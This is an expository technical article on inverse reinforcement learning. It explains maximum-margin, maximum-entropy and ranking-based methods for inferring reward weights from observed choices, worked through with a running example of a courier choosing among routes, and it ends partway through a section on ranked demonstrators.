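# Inferring values from observed choices: maximum-margin and ranking-based inverse reinforcement learning

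## What it means to infer values from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function, a rule that scores states or actions, from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. In IRL, someone records what a driver, a pilot or a computer program does, and an algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain the recording. The person or system observed is the demonstrator, and each recorded sequence of states and actions is a demonstration, or trajectory.

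Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. According to Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), he was interested partly in modelling human and animal behaviour, which is hard to specify by hand. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Russell, presented three algorithms for the problem. Two require the demonstrator's complete rule of behaviour, and the third works from a finite set of trajectories. Ng and Russell also found that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour, a difficulty the field has worked on since. To choose among them, they preferred a reward function that makes the observed behaviour score as far as possible above its alternatives, which is the idea behind maximum-margin methods.

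Economists began studying a closely related problem earlier. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare IRL with dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics that estimates people's preferences from their decisions over time. They find that the two fields began separately but have converged on similar mathematics.

### States, rewards and features

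Most IRL methods describe the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. For a courier driving a parcel across town, the state is the junction she has reached and the traffic around it, and an action is a turn. One transition probability is the chance that turning onto the ring road lands her in a jam. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier in the trip.

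A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, for example "at the station, take the ring road nine times in ten". The reward function R(s, a) might give 2 points for a fast stretch and subtract 5 for speeding past a school. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a point earned two steps from now counts as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 points today. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, discounted or not, and the value of a policy is its average return.

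Scoring every state separately would leave far too many numbers to estimate, so a common approach is to assume that the reward depends on a short list of measured properties. These are the features, φ, and the weights w say how much each one counts:

R(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a)

Inferring the reward then means finding w. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known application in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

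The running example reduces the courier's problem to a single decision with no discounting. Her choice set contains three routes, each with a score for speed and a score for care. Her true weights are 0.6 for speed and 0.8 for care.

| Route | Speed | Care | Return under w = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3.2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4.2 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 3.8 |

She takes B. An observer sees the three pairs of scores and the choice of B, but neither the weights nor the last column.

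A policy's feature expectations, written μ, are the discounted feature totals it produces on average. If the courier takes B on four days out of five and C on the fifth, her feature expectations are 0.8 × (3, 3) + 0.2 × (1, 4) = (2.6, 3.2). Because the reward is linear in the features, the value of her policy is w·μ = 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 3.2 = 4.12, which equals her average daily return. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have equal value whatever the weights are, and several methods use this fact.

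### Why infer a reward instead of copying the behaviour

Behaviour cloning is a simpler approach that copies the demonstrator without inferring a reward. It trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, much as an image classifier predicts a label from a picture. It is easy to set up and often works. The main argument for inferring a reward instead is that copied behaviour may fail when circumstances change.

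Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a city quickly and can learn from an expert's routes. A robot that copies the expert learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but has little information about what to do at intersections the expert never visited. A robot that infers that the expert prefers higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can apply those preferences anywhere on the map. Copying is also vulnerable to what they call covariate shift, in which small errors lead the robot into situations the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger errors. And a policy that suits the demonstrator may not suit a machine with a different body.

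Russell argued early on, as Arora and Doshi report, that a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy useless while the reward function stays the same. Economists rely on the same property to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour alone shows almost nothing about what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study by Gillingham and colleagues that estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the high tax and then computed how the car market would settle under other rates. In the model, a lower car tax combined with a higher fuel tax left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut emissions. This prediction is only as good as the estimated preferences, but a copy of past behaviour could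 not have produced it.

Another reason to infer values, rather than only imitate behaviour, is to exceed human performance. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an essay on the mathematical foundations of reward learning, uses chess as its example. A program trained to imitate strong human players might slightly surpass them by combining the best play of many, but it needs an objective to maximise if it is to invent new strategies and outclass people entirely. The essay adds that IRL can learn from ordinary behaviour without anyone labelling it, so it has far more data available than methods that ask people to rate outputs.

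Learning a reward is not always better than learning a policy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) recommends asking whether the reward or the policy is the more compact description of the behaviour. For a four-legged robot choosing where to put its feet, a learned reward carries over to new terrain. For handling objects, the relevant features are often hard to extract from the scene, and a policy can work without them. A wrong reward also transfers as readily as a correct one, and a machine optimising it in a new setting has no demonstrations from similar situations to constrain its behaviour.

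### Every method needs a behavioural model

Nobody can observe a reward function in data, so an algorithm needs an assumed rule, called a behavioural model, to infer rewards from choices. Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator is optimal, meaning that it always takes an action with the highest expected return. An optimal courier with weights (0.6, 0.8) takes B every day.

Real people are less consistent, and the most common way to allow for this is Boltzmann rationality. Better options are exponentially more likely, but any option can occur:

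P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions. β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows her behaviour approaches optimality. With β = 1 the courier takes B on about 49% of days, C on 33% and A on 18%. With β = 5 the figures are roughly 88%, 12% and under 1%. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses both models and a third standard one, based on causal entropy, in which the demonstrator gives up some return for more varied actions.

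What we can infer from a single observation depends on the choice of model. Suppose the courier takes C one morning. Under optimality, that trip rules out the weights (0.6, 0.8), since B would have earned more. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the trip is unremarkable, because a courier with those weights would be expected to take C one day in three.

Choices can also look random without containing any mistakes. Rawat and Rust point out that an MDP generally has a single best action in each state, so an optimal agent would have no reason to vary its action in the same state. Econometricians explain the variety in real data by assuming that the observer sees only part of the state. Perhaps the courier took C because she knew a street market was blocking B. The same probability formula can describe a courier who makes a mistake and one who knows more than the observer, but a machine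 should avoid repeating the mistake and should copy the informed choice if it has the same information.

*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* holds that the real link between preferences and behaviour is too complicated for any behavioural model to capture exactly. This seems almost certainly right, so a method's usefulness depends on how sensitive the inferred reward is to errors in the model. A mismatch between the assumed model or choice set and the real one is called misspecification.

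### Three different targets

People who say that a system "learns values from behaviour" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The least demanding target is to reproduce the behaviour. The natural test is to hide some of the recorded choices, fit the method to the rest, and count how many of the hidden ones it predicts correctly. Arora and Doshi note a limitation of comparing policies state by state. Two policies can agree almost everywhere but differ in the one state where the right action decides whether the task succeeds, and that difference will barely affect the score.

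Finding the reward behind the behaviour is harder than reproducing the behaviour. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of known features. They state that their algorithm "may never recover the expert's reward function" but will still perform close to the expert as judged by that reward. This is enough for someone who wants a car that drives as well as the expert in the same conditions, but it may not reveal what the expert cares about.

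An inferred reward is better judged by regret, the true return lost by acting on it instead of the true reward, than by the distance between its weights and the true ones. The weights (6, 8) lie at a distance of 9 from the courier's (0.6, 0.8), yet they rank every possible set of routes exactly as hers do. The weights (0.8, 0.6) lie at a distance of only 0.28 and also favour B among the three routes, but if roadworks close B, a planner using them picks A, where the courier would pick C. Their regret is zero while B is open and 3.8 − 3.2 = 0.6 once it closes, so regret must be measured in new situations to distinguish a recovered reward from one that only fits the observed choices. Arora and Doshi discuss a close counterpart, inverse learning error, and note that computing it requires the true reward, which an experimenter has only in a controlled evaluation.

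The third target is the intended values, which are what the designers or users want the agent to pursue. Suppose the courier's employer carries medical samples and wants her to give care much more weight than she does, with weights of 0.28 for speed and 0.96 for care. The routes then score 2.08, 3.72 and 4.12, so the employer would want her to take C. An algorithm that recovered the courier's own weights perfectly would succeed at the second target but fail at this one. More recorded trips would not help, because they reflect only her weights.

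The same gap can arise when a designer writes the reward by hand. DeepMind (2021) presents this as a thought experiment in which Alice, a designer, must turn a task she has in mind into a signal that Bob, a learning agent, can learn from. The task may begin as a phrase such as "balance this pole", and the signal may not capture what she meant. Success here means matching what the designers intended, so testing for it requires evidence beyond the demonstrations, such as the designers' stated aims or their judgments on cases the demonstrator never faced. This is the least standardised of the three tests.

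### Imperfect demonstrations and the evidence about them

Demonstrations can be noisy, sparse or confounded. They are noisy when the demonstrator sometimes chooses an option that is worse by her own reward. They are sparse when the recordings are few or cover few situations, so most of the choices the reward applies to never appear. They are confounded when an unrecorded cause affects both the choice and its outcome. For example, a dispatcher's unrecorded radio warnings might steer the courier away from a road on just the days when it is dangerous.

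Researchers have studied these problems with proofs, causal analysis and simulations, which differ in what they can establish. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, even with unlimited data, but whether people meet those assumptions is an empirical question. Causal analysis uses a diagram of what influences what to work out which quantities researchers could learn from the recorded data if the diagram were correct. In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the true reward and so can compute regret exactly, but also chooses the demonstrator's mistakes, which may be more regular than real ones.

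Because recorded human choices come from real people, they contain mistakes and have hidden causes, and there is no known true reward to compare an inferred one against. Usually the only check available is how well the inferred reward predicts held-out choices. Rawat and Rust cite a Google Maps project that they believe is the largest published application of IRL. It fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and reported a 16–24% improvement in route quality. This improvement is evidence that the function is useful for choosing routes, but it does not show whether travellers' reasons match the function's parameters.

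With language models, developers know the training reward, but nobody scripts the resulting behaviour line by line. Researchers can therefore compare an inferred reward directly with the known one. This comparison is limited because training on a reward does not guarantee that the finished model pursues it.

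## Maximum-margin methods: the observed choice must beat the alternatives

An observer who sees the courier take route B can infer that her weight on care is at least half her weight on speed, since otherwise A would score higher, and at most twice her weight on speed, since otherwise C would score higher. Any weights within these limits explain the choice, including weights of zero, under which all three routes tie.

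Maximum-margin methods choose among these candidates by requiring B to win clearly. The margin is the amount by which the observed choice outscores an alternative. B has scores (3, 3), A has (4, 1) and C has (1, 4), so for weights w₁ on speed and w₂ on care:

margin over A = −w₁ + 2w₂
margin over C = 2w₁ − w₂

Doubling the weights doubles both margins, so a fair comparison needs weights of a fixed length, here 1. Under the courier's true weights (0.6, 0.8), B beats A by 1.0 and C by 0.4. Under (0.707, 0.707), B beats each by 0.707. No other weights of length 1 make the smaller margin as large, so an observer using this rule infers that the courier values speed and care equally.

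These weights reproduce her choice of B, but they fail on some new choices. Suppose she later chooses between route D, with scores (5, 1), and route E, with scores (1.5, 4). The inferred weights give D 4.24 and E 3.89, so a planner using them takes D. Her true weights give D 3.8 and E 4.1, so she would take E, and the planner's regret is 0.3.

The error comes from the rule for breaking ties among explanations. Equal weights lie midway between the two limits, and those limits depend on which other routes were available. If A had been the only alternative, weights of about (−0.447, 0.894) would have given the largest margin, and the observer would have concluded that the courier dislikes speed.

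### Ng and Russell's linear program

A courier crossing a town makes a sequence of choices, each affecting the choices open to her later. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* extended the idea of a margin to sequential choices. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) restate the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* and derive its constraints as follows.

Give each state s an unknown reward r(s), and suppose that the demonstrator's complete policy is known. Let P* be the table of transition probabilities when she follows that policy, and Pₐ the table when she takes some other action a. The value v of each state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever she goes next:

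v = r + γP*v, which gives v = (I − γP*)⁻¹r

(I is the identity matrix.) Her policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average, so P*v must be at least as large as Pₐv in every state. The reward for the present state is the same whatever she does, so it drops out of the comparison. Substituting for v gives

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹r ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Only r is unknown, and each line is a linear inequality in r. A town with 100 junctions and four possible turns at each gives 300 inequalities, because the chosen turn at each junction is compared with three alternatives.

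Many rewards satisfy all the inequalities, including any reward that is the same everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore added an objective:

maximise Σₛ (value of her action in s − value of the next-best action in s) − λ Σₛ |r(s)|

The first sum favours rewards under which each of her actions clearly beats the runner-up. The second penalises large rewards and tends to leave most states with a reward of exactly zero. The program also limits the size of each r(s), since otherwise scaling up r would increase the gaps indefinitely. A standard linear-programming solver can then find the best r.

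λ has a strong effect on the answer. Take the courier's single decision again, ignore the features, and give each route its own reward between −1 and 1. With λ below 0.5, the program gives B a reward of 1 and the other two −1. With λ between 0.5 and 1, only B has a reward other than zero. Above 1, the penalty outweighs any gap and all three rewards are zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists and suggest searching for a λ just below it, which gives the simplest reward that still explains something.

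Separate rewards for A, B and C carry no information about D or E. Ng and Russell's second algorithm replaces them with weights on features, which can be used to score new states. In the courier example, with each weight limited to between −1 and 1, the algorithm sets every weight to 1 when λ is below 0.5 and to 0 when λ is above 0.5.

When the demonstrator is optimal and her whole policy is known, the objective can work well. Zhu and colleagues tested it on a 16 × 16 grid and recovered a reward with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one (1 would mean identical up to scale, and a random reward would score about 0). The recovered reward's optimal policy matched the demonstrator's in 94% of states.

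Inconsistent behaviour causes more trouble, because the program requires every observed action to be optimal under one reward. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an experimental animal that pursues several goals in turn, and may go left from a spot for one goal and right from the same spot for the next. The program is then likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. Their remedy is to split the recording into stretches with one goal each and infer a reward for each, which requires knowing when the goals changed. For large state spaces, lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a version that samples some of the constraints and penalises violations instead of forbidding them.

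The transition probabilities can also be wrong, because an observer often has to estimate them from data. A reward that makes the policy optimal under the estimated probabilities may not make it optimal under the true ones. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that earlier methods did not guarantee optimality under the true probabilities, and gives such a guarantee for a related method based on support vector machines, which separate two groups of points by the widest possible gap.

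### Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning

Ng and Russell's program compares the demonstrator's action with the alternatives one state at a time. Abbeel and Ng compare whole policies by their feature expectations, which the observer can estimate by averaging the feature totals of recorded trajectories. A realistic problem has far too many policies to list, so their algorithm builds up a list of rivals as it goes:

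1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the largest margin t.
3. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 solves the same problem as a support vector machine. The demonstrator's feature expectations are a point on one side of a boundary, and the rivals' are points on the other. The boundary is chosen to leave the widest gap between the two sides, and the vector w is perpendicular to it.

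For the courier, suppose the list starts with A. The weights that give B the largest margin over A are (−0.447, 0.894), with a margin of 2.24. These weights penalise speed, so the best route under them is C, which joins the list. The weights that give B the largest margin over both A and C are (0.707, 0.707), with a margin of 0.707. The best route under these weights is B, so B joins the list too. The demonstrator's route is now on the list and can't beat itself, so the margin can't exceed zero and the algorithm stops.

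When it stops, no weights of length 1 or less exist under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by more than ε. The true weights are among those covered, as long as the true reward is a weighted sum of the features and the weights are scaled to have length at most 1. At least one policy on the list must therefore come within ε of the demonstrator by her own reward, though the algorithm can't tell which. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer could inspect the policies and choose one. Alternatively, the algorithm can mix them, picking one at random at the start of each run, so that the mixture's feature expectations μ come as close as possible to the demonstrator's, μ_E. The difference in value is then at most

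|w·μ − w·μ_E| ≤ (length of w) × (distance from μ to μ_E) ≤ 1 × ε.

The inequality holds for every w of length at most 1, so the observer doesn't need to know the true one.

Abbeel and Ng also prove that the loop ends reasonably soon. With k features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the number of rounds is at most of the order of

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)).

In each round the nearest mixture moves closer to μ_E by at least a fixed proportion, for as long as the distance exceeds ε. A second theorem concerns the number of recorded trajectories, m. To come within ε of the demonstrator with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

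m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

With two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 7,000 trajectories. The largest possible return is then 10, so ε is 5% of it. Halving ε quadruples the number of trajectories. The formula gives a sufficient number, but far fewer can be enough in practice. Abbeel and Ng used a single two-minute recording for each style in their driving demonstrations. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest approximation error.

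These guarantees cover performance but not recovery of the true reward. In the courier's last round, for example, B itself is on the list, so the best achievable margin is zero, and every set of weights between the original limits achieves it.

A courier who sometimes errs creates a different problem. In the earlier case, she takes B on four days out of five and C on the fifth. The algorithm can match her feature expectations exactly by mixing B and C in the same proportions. This earns 4.12 a day by her own reward, while taking B every day would earn 4.2. The only weights of length 1 that make her behaviour optimal are (0.447, 0.894), under which B and C tie. Her trips along C are mistakes by her own weights, but they look like evidence that she values care twice as much as speed.

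Abbeel and Ng also give a version without the quadratic program in step 2. It tracks a single mixture of the policies found so far, sets w to point from that mixture towards μ_E, and moves the mixture closer to μ_E in each round. It has the same guarantees, and in their tests it converged slightly faster.

### Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich's maximum margin planning

Mobile robots often plan routes by assigning a cost to each patch of ground and searching for the path with the lowest total cost. Engineers used to tune these costs by hand, even though they could usually draw the path they wanted. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) developed a way to learn the costs from drawn paths. Their stated aim is to reproduce behaviour, and they take no position on whether the person drawing has an underlying reward. Training can use many maps with different starting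 points and goals. A single set of weights must work on all of them so that the planner can be used on new maps.

Their main change is to make the required margin depend on the alternative. The designer supplies a loss L(y), a number for how bad it would be to produce path y instead of the demonstrated path. A simple choice is the number of map cells that y visits and the demonstration doesn't. The program then looks for the shortest weights that satisfy

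w·f(demonstrated path) + ζ ≥ w·f(y) + L(y) for every path y,

where f(y) is the feature total of path y and ζ, called a slack variable, is the amount by which a demonstration may fall short. The program adds a penalty for slack to the squared length of w, so a setting C controls how much it will shorten the weights at the expense of violating margins:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C × (average slack)

The margin by which a path must lose is small if the path barely differs from the demonstration and large if it is very bad. When all the losses are equal, finding the shortest weight vector that achieves a fixed margin is the same problem as finding the largest margin for a weight vector of fixed length. For the courier, requiring B to beat both A and C by 1 gives the weights (1, 1), which point in the same direction as (0.707, 0.707).

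Now suppose that A leaves B's streets for two road segments and C for only one, and that the designer uses those counts as losses. If the program allows no slack, B must win by 2 over A and by 1 over C:

−w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 2
2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1

The shortest weights that satisfy both are (4/3, 5/3), in the direction (4, 5). Swapping the two losses gives the direction (5, 4). All of these weights reproduce the observed choice of B, but they rank D and E differently.

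| Source of the weights | Direction (speed, care) | Choice among A, B, C | Choice between D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| The courier's true weights | (0.6, 0.8) | B | E |
| Equal losses | (1, 1) | B | D |
| Loss of 2 for A, 1 for C | (4, 5) | B | E |
| Loss of 1 for A, 2 for C | (5, 4) | B | D |

The recorded data are the same in the last three rows, so only the designer's losses determine which new route the planner takes. The losses of 2 and 1 give weights close to the courier's true ones only by luck. To get her weights exactly, the designer would need losses in the ratio 1.0 to 0.4, which are the margins under her true reward, and a designer who already knew those margins would have little need to infer her reward.

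Ratliff and colleagues present this influence as an advantage. They recommend using the loss to mark certain actions as poor, and also suggest constraining the weights directly, for instance by requiring that one kind of terrain be penalized at least twice as heavily as another. Designers can then build their own intentions into the result, which is useful if the aim is to match intended values, but it means the learned weights can't be read as a measurement of the demonstrator's values. The designer's influence is also limited, because without slack, no choice of losses can make care count more than twice as much as speed. At any higher ratio, including the roughly 3.4 that the employer with the medical samples wanted, C would beat B.

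Checking the constraint against every possible path would be slow, but checking it against the most competitive path is enough. Ratliff and colleagues find that path by running an ordinary route planner on a map with the loss added to the reward. They then shift the weights towards the features of the demonstrated path and away from those of the planner's path, shrink all the weights slightly, and repeat. This is the subgradient method, a form of gradient descent for functions with sharp corners.

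Suppose the courier's training starts from zero weights, with a loss of 2 for A and 1 for C. All the rewards are zero, so A has the highest total because of its loss. With a step size of 0.5, the weights move by half of B − A, to (−0.5, 1). C now has the highest total, with a score of 3.5 plus its loss of 1, so the next step moves the weights by half of B − C. Ignoring the shrinkage, they reach (0.5, 0.5). Training adds the loss to the scores of bad routes, which makes them harder for B to beat than they will be later.

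With a small constant step size, the method quickly approaches a region around the best weights. With steps that shrink over time, it converges to the best weights themselves, but more slowly. Ratliff and colleagues also prove a result for a planner that handles n problems in turn and sees the correct path after each one. If some weights w* would have met every margin, and the features are suitably scaled, the planner's total loss is at most

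‖w*‖ × √(n(1 + ln n)),

so its average loss per problem falls towards zero. The loss here is the designer's measure of disagreement with the demonstration, which is different from the return lost under the demonstrator's own reward. The bound also assumes that a perfect w* exists. When it doesn't, Ratliff and colleagues have a weaker guarantee that compares the planner with the best weights available.

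Their experiments used overhead images and laser scans of real terrain. After training on one example path that followed a road, the planner stayed on roads in a part of the map not used for training. When the example path kept to the trees instead, so did the planner's routes. For comparison, they trained a classifier to predict the next step directly. It predicted 70–85% of steps correctly, but its complete routes matched the demonstrations poorly.

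Soft margins are still a standard way to write the problem. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combines them with Ng and Russell's state-by-state constraints, requiring the demonstrated action to beat each alternative by a margin of 1 in every state, with slack for violations.

### Syed and Schapire's game

Abbeel and Ng guarantee that a policy matching the demonstrator's feature expectations does almost as well as she does, but such a policy also can't do much better. Syed and Schapire show in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the learner can sometimes do better than the demonstrator if it knows the sign of each weight, that is, whether more of a feature is good or bad.

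They treat the problem as a game between two players. The learner chooses a policy, or a random mixture of policies, and an opponent chooses the weights. The opponent must respect the known signs, so after flipping the sign of any bad feature, the weights can't be negative, and they must add up to 1. The learner tries to maximise its advantage over the demonstrator, and the opponent tries to minimise it:

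v* = max over policies, min over weights, of (w·μ − w·μ_E)

v* can't be negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the result is the same if the opponent has to reveal its weights first, and a learner who knows the weights can play an optimal policy, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's. The learner is therefore guaranteed a value of at least the demonstrator's plus v*, minus a small error ε. This holds whatever the true weights are, as long as their signs are right.

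A courier who alternates between routes A and C has feature expectations of (2.5, 2.5), and an algorithm that matched them would alternate too. Route B scores (3, 3), half a point better on both features, so someone who knows only that speed and care are both good can conclude that B is better, and v* is 0.5. Under the true weights, B earns 4.2 and alternating averages 3.5, a gain of 0.7.

Knowing the signs helps only when the demonstrator gives something up and gets nothing in return, so it doesn't correct every mistake. For the courier who takes B four days out of five and C on the fifth, v* is zero. Taking B every day would raise speed from 2.6 to 3 but lower care from 3.2 to 3, and we can't tell whether that is an improvement without knowing the weights.

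To solve the game, Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights on all features. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the demonstrator. It returns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. With k features, the number of rounds grows with ln k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k ln k, a large difference when there are thousands of features. Because an imagined opponent chooses the weights, they are even less suitable than Abbeel and Ng's as an estimate of what the demonstrator values.

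In a driving simulation, one demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced the demonstrator's 2.23 collisions per second. Syed and Schapire's method was also given the signs of the feature weights (negative for collisions and leaving the road, positive for speed), and it drove at medium speed with no collisions. The improvement came from these signs. If one had been wrong, the guarantee would no longer have covered the true weights. When a sign is uncertain, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature makes v* zero and reduces the method to imitation.

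### Noisy choices and the maximum-entropy alternative

All of these methods except the game look for weights under which the observed behaviour wins, and there may be none. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) argue in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximum margin planning has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They say this happens often, either because the demonstrator makes mistakes or because the planner's model leaves out part of what the demonstrator responds to. If a courier takes B on Monday and C on Tuesday in the same recorded conditions, for example, the weights would have to make B beat C by a margin and also C beat B by a margin, which is impossible.

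The obvious response is to add slack variables, which Ratliff and colleagues included from the start. Slack guarantees that the program has a solution, but whether that solution is informative depends on how noisy the choices are.

Suppose a courier has true weights (0.6, 0.8) and follows the Boltzmann model from the previous section. Each of her trips is a separate demonstration, with a loss of 1 for any other route, and the program penalises slack linearly with a large enough coefficient. If she is fairly reliable, with β = 5, the program returns (1, 1), as if she had taken B every day. The other 12% of trips become slack, and the program ignores how often she took each of the other routes. If she is less reliable, with β = 1, the program returns (0, 0). Scoring B above the other routes would reduce the slack on fewer than half of her trips and increase it on the rest, so the best solution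 scores all routes equally. More data won't help in either case, because the proportion of trips on each route stays the same.

Ziebart and colleagues replace the margin with a probability for each path. Like Abbeel and Ng, they require the model to match the demonstrator's average feature totals. Many probability distributions do this, and they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as spread out as the requirement allows. It has the form

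P(path) = exp(w·f(path)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all paths. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, applied to whole paths instead of single actions. To fit the weights, the algorithm repeatedly compares the demonstrator's average feature totals with the model's and adjusts w in the direction of the difference. Once they match, Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee carries over.

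For the less reliable courier, the proportions themselves reveal the weights. The logarithm of the ratio of B trips to A trips is 1.0, and for B to C it is 0.4. Setting these equal to the two margins gives

−w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.0
2w₁ − w₂ = 0.4

and the solution is (0.6, 0.8), her true weights. The same records led the soft-margin program to (0, 0).

This success depends on whether her mistakes follow the assumed formula with β = 1 and whether there are enough trips to estimate the proportions. If an observer recorded only five trips, four along B and one along C, the best-fitting weights would grow without limit in the direction (1, 2), because the fit would keep improving as the probability of A approached zero. A penalty on the size of the weights prevents this, and Ziebart and colleagues use a training method with a similar effect.

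Scoring whole paths also gives different probabilities from the Boltzmann model when a trip involves several decisions. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three paths of equal reward, two of which begin with the same turn. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. A model that applies the Boltzmann formula at each junction gives one half to the path with its own first turn and a quarter to each of the other two, so a path's probability depends on how the roads branch as well as on its reward. Ziebart and colleagues' formula is exact only when the outcome of each action is certain. When outcomes are uncertain, they use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

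The comparison used records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Each method learned from one set of trips and then predicted the routes of 7,403 others, given each trip's start and destination.

| Method | Average share of route distance predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction (most likely path) | 77.3% | 50.4% |
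| Maximum entropy over whole paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Ziebart and colleagues report that the maximum-entropy model's advantage over each of the other models is statistically significant. Its advantage over maximum margin planning is modest, at 3.5 percentage points of distance, and predicting the fastest route came within 6.4 points of the best result. These results support the criticism that margin methods handle noisy choices poorly, but only for route prediction.

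## Ranking methods: better demonstrations must score higher

Maximum-margin methods look for a reward function under which the observed choice scores higher than the alternatives. They work badly when the demonstrator is far from optimal, because the reward function then has to score poor behaviour above better alternatives. Ranking methods don't require any demonstration to be optimal. A person or a rule orders the demonstrations from worse to better, and the learner looks for a reward function that gives the better ones higher returns.

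Suppose the courier has just moved to town and tries only two routes, F with scores (1, 1) and G with scores (2, 2), although A, B and C are also open to her. By her own weights, F has a reward of 1.4 and G has a reward of 2.8. If an observer assumes that G was the best of the five routes, only weights of zero fit. G is at least as good as F only if increasing speed and care together doesn't lower the reward, and at least as good as B only if increasing them together doesn't raise it. The comparisons with A and C then rule out all weights except zero. An observer who assumes only that G was better than F can still infer useful weights. The weights that put G furthest above F are (0.707, 0.707), and the best route under them is B, which has a reward of 4.2, 50% more than her best demonstration.

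*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a change from finding a reward that justifies the demonstrations to finding one that explains their ranking. Requiring better demonstrations to score higher also rules out the all-zero reward, which scores them all the same. The learner still needs demonstrations that differ in informative ways. F and G differ by the same amount in speed and care, so the learner infers equal weights for the two, and A and C tie.

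### Castro, Li and Zhang's margins between ranks

If we watch only an expert, we can miss large differences among the options the expert avoids. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, prove this with an example in which an agent chooses among three actions. The first is best, so an expert always takes it. The second is terrible, and the third is much better than the second. A reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the others explains the expert's behaviour perfectly, but if the first action became unavailable, a planner using this reward would rank the other two equally. Similarly, the weights inferred from the courier's choice of B, (0.707, 0.707), score A and C equally at 3.54, although her true weights put C ahead by 0.6.

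Their remedy is to include demonstrators of varying skill, sorted into k ranks. They adapt ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories such as star ratings, where the order is known but the distances between categories are not. The program estimates each demonstrator's feature expectations μ, then looks for weights w and a pair of thresholds between each rank and the next. Demonstrators in rank r should score no more than a_r, and those in rank r + 1 should score at least b_r. The margin between the two ranks is b_r − a_r. The program solves

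maximise Σ (b_r − a_r) − C × (total slack)

with w of length at most 1 and the thresholds in order. Slack and C work as they do in maximum margin planning. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the program needs no reinforcement learning, only the feature expectations and the ranks.

For the courier, suppose the observer learns the full order of her three original routes: B, then C, then A. Her choice of B alone limited care to between half and twice the weight of speed, a range of 36.9 degrees in direction. Ranking C over A adds

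3w₂ − 3w₁ ≥ 0,

so care must count for at least as much as speed. The range shrinks to 18.4 degrees, exactly half. If the observer makes the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring routes as large as possible, the answer is about (0.625, 0.781), with each gap equal to 0.47. These weights give E 4.06 and D 3.90, so the planner now takes E, as the courier would.

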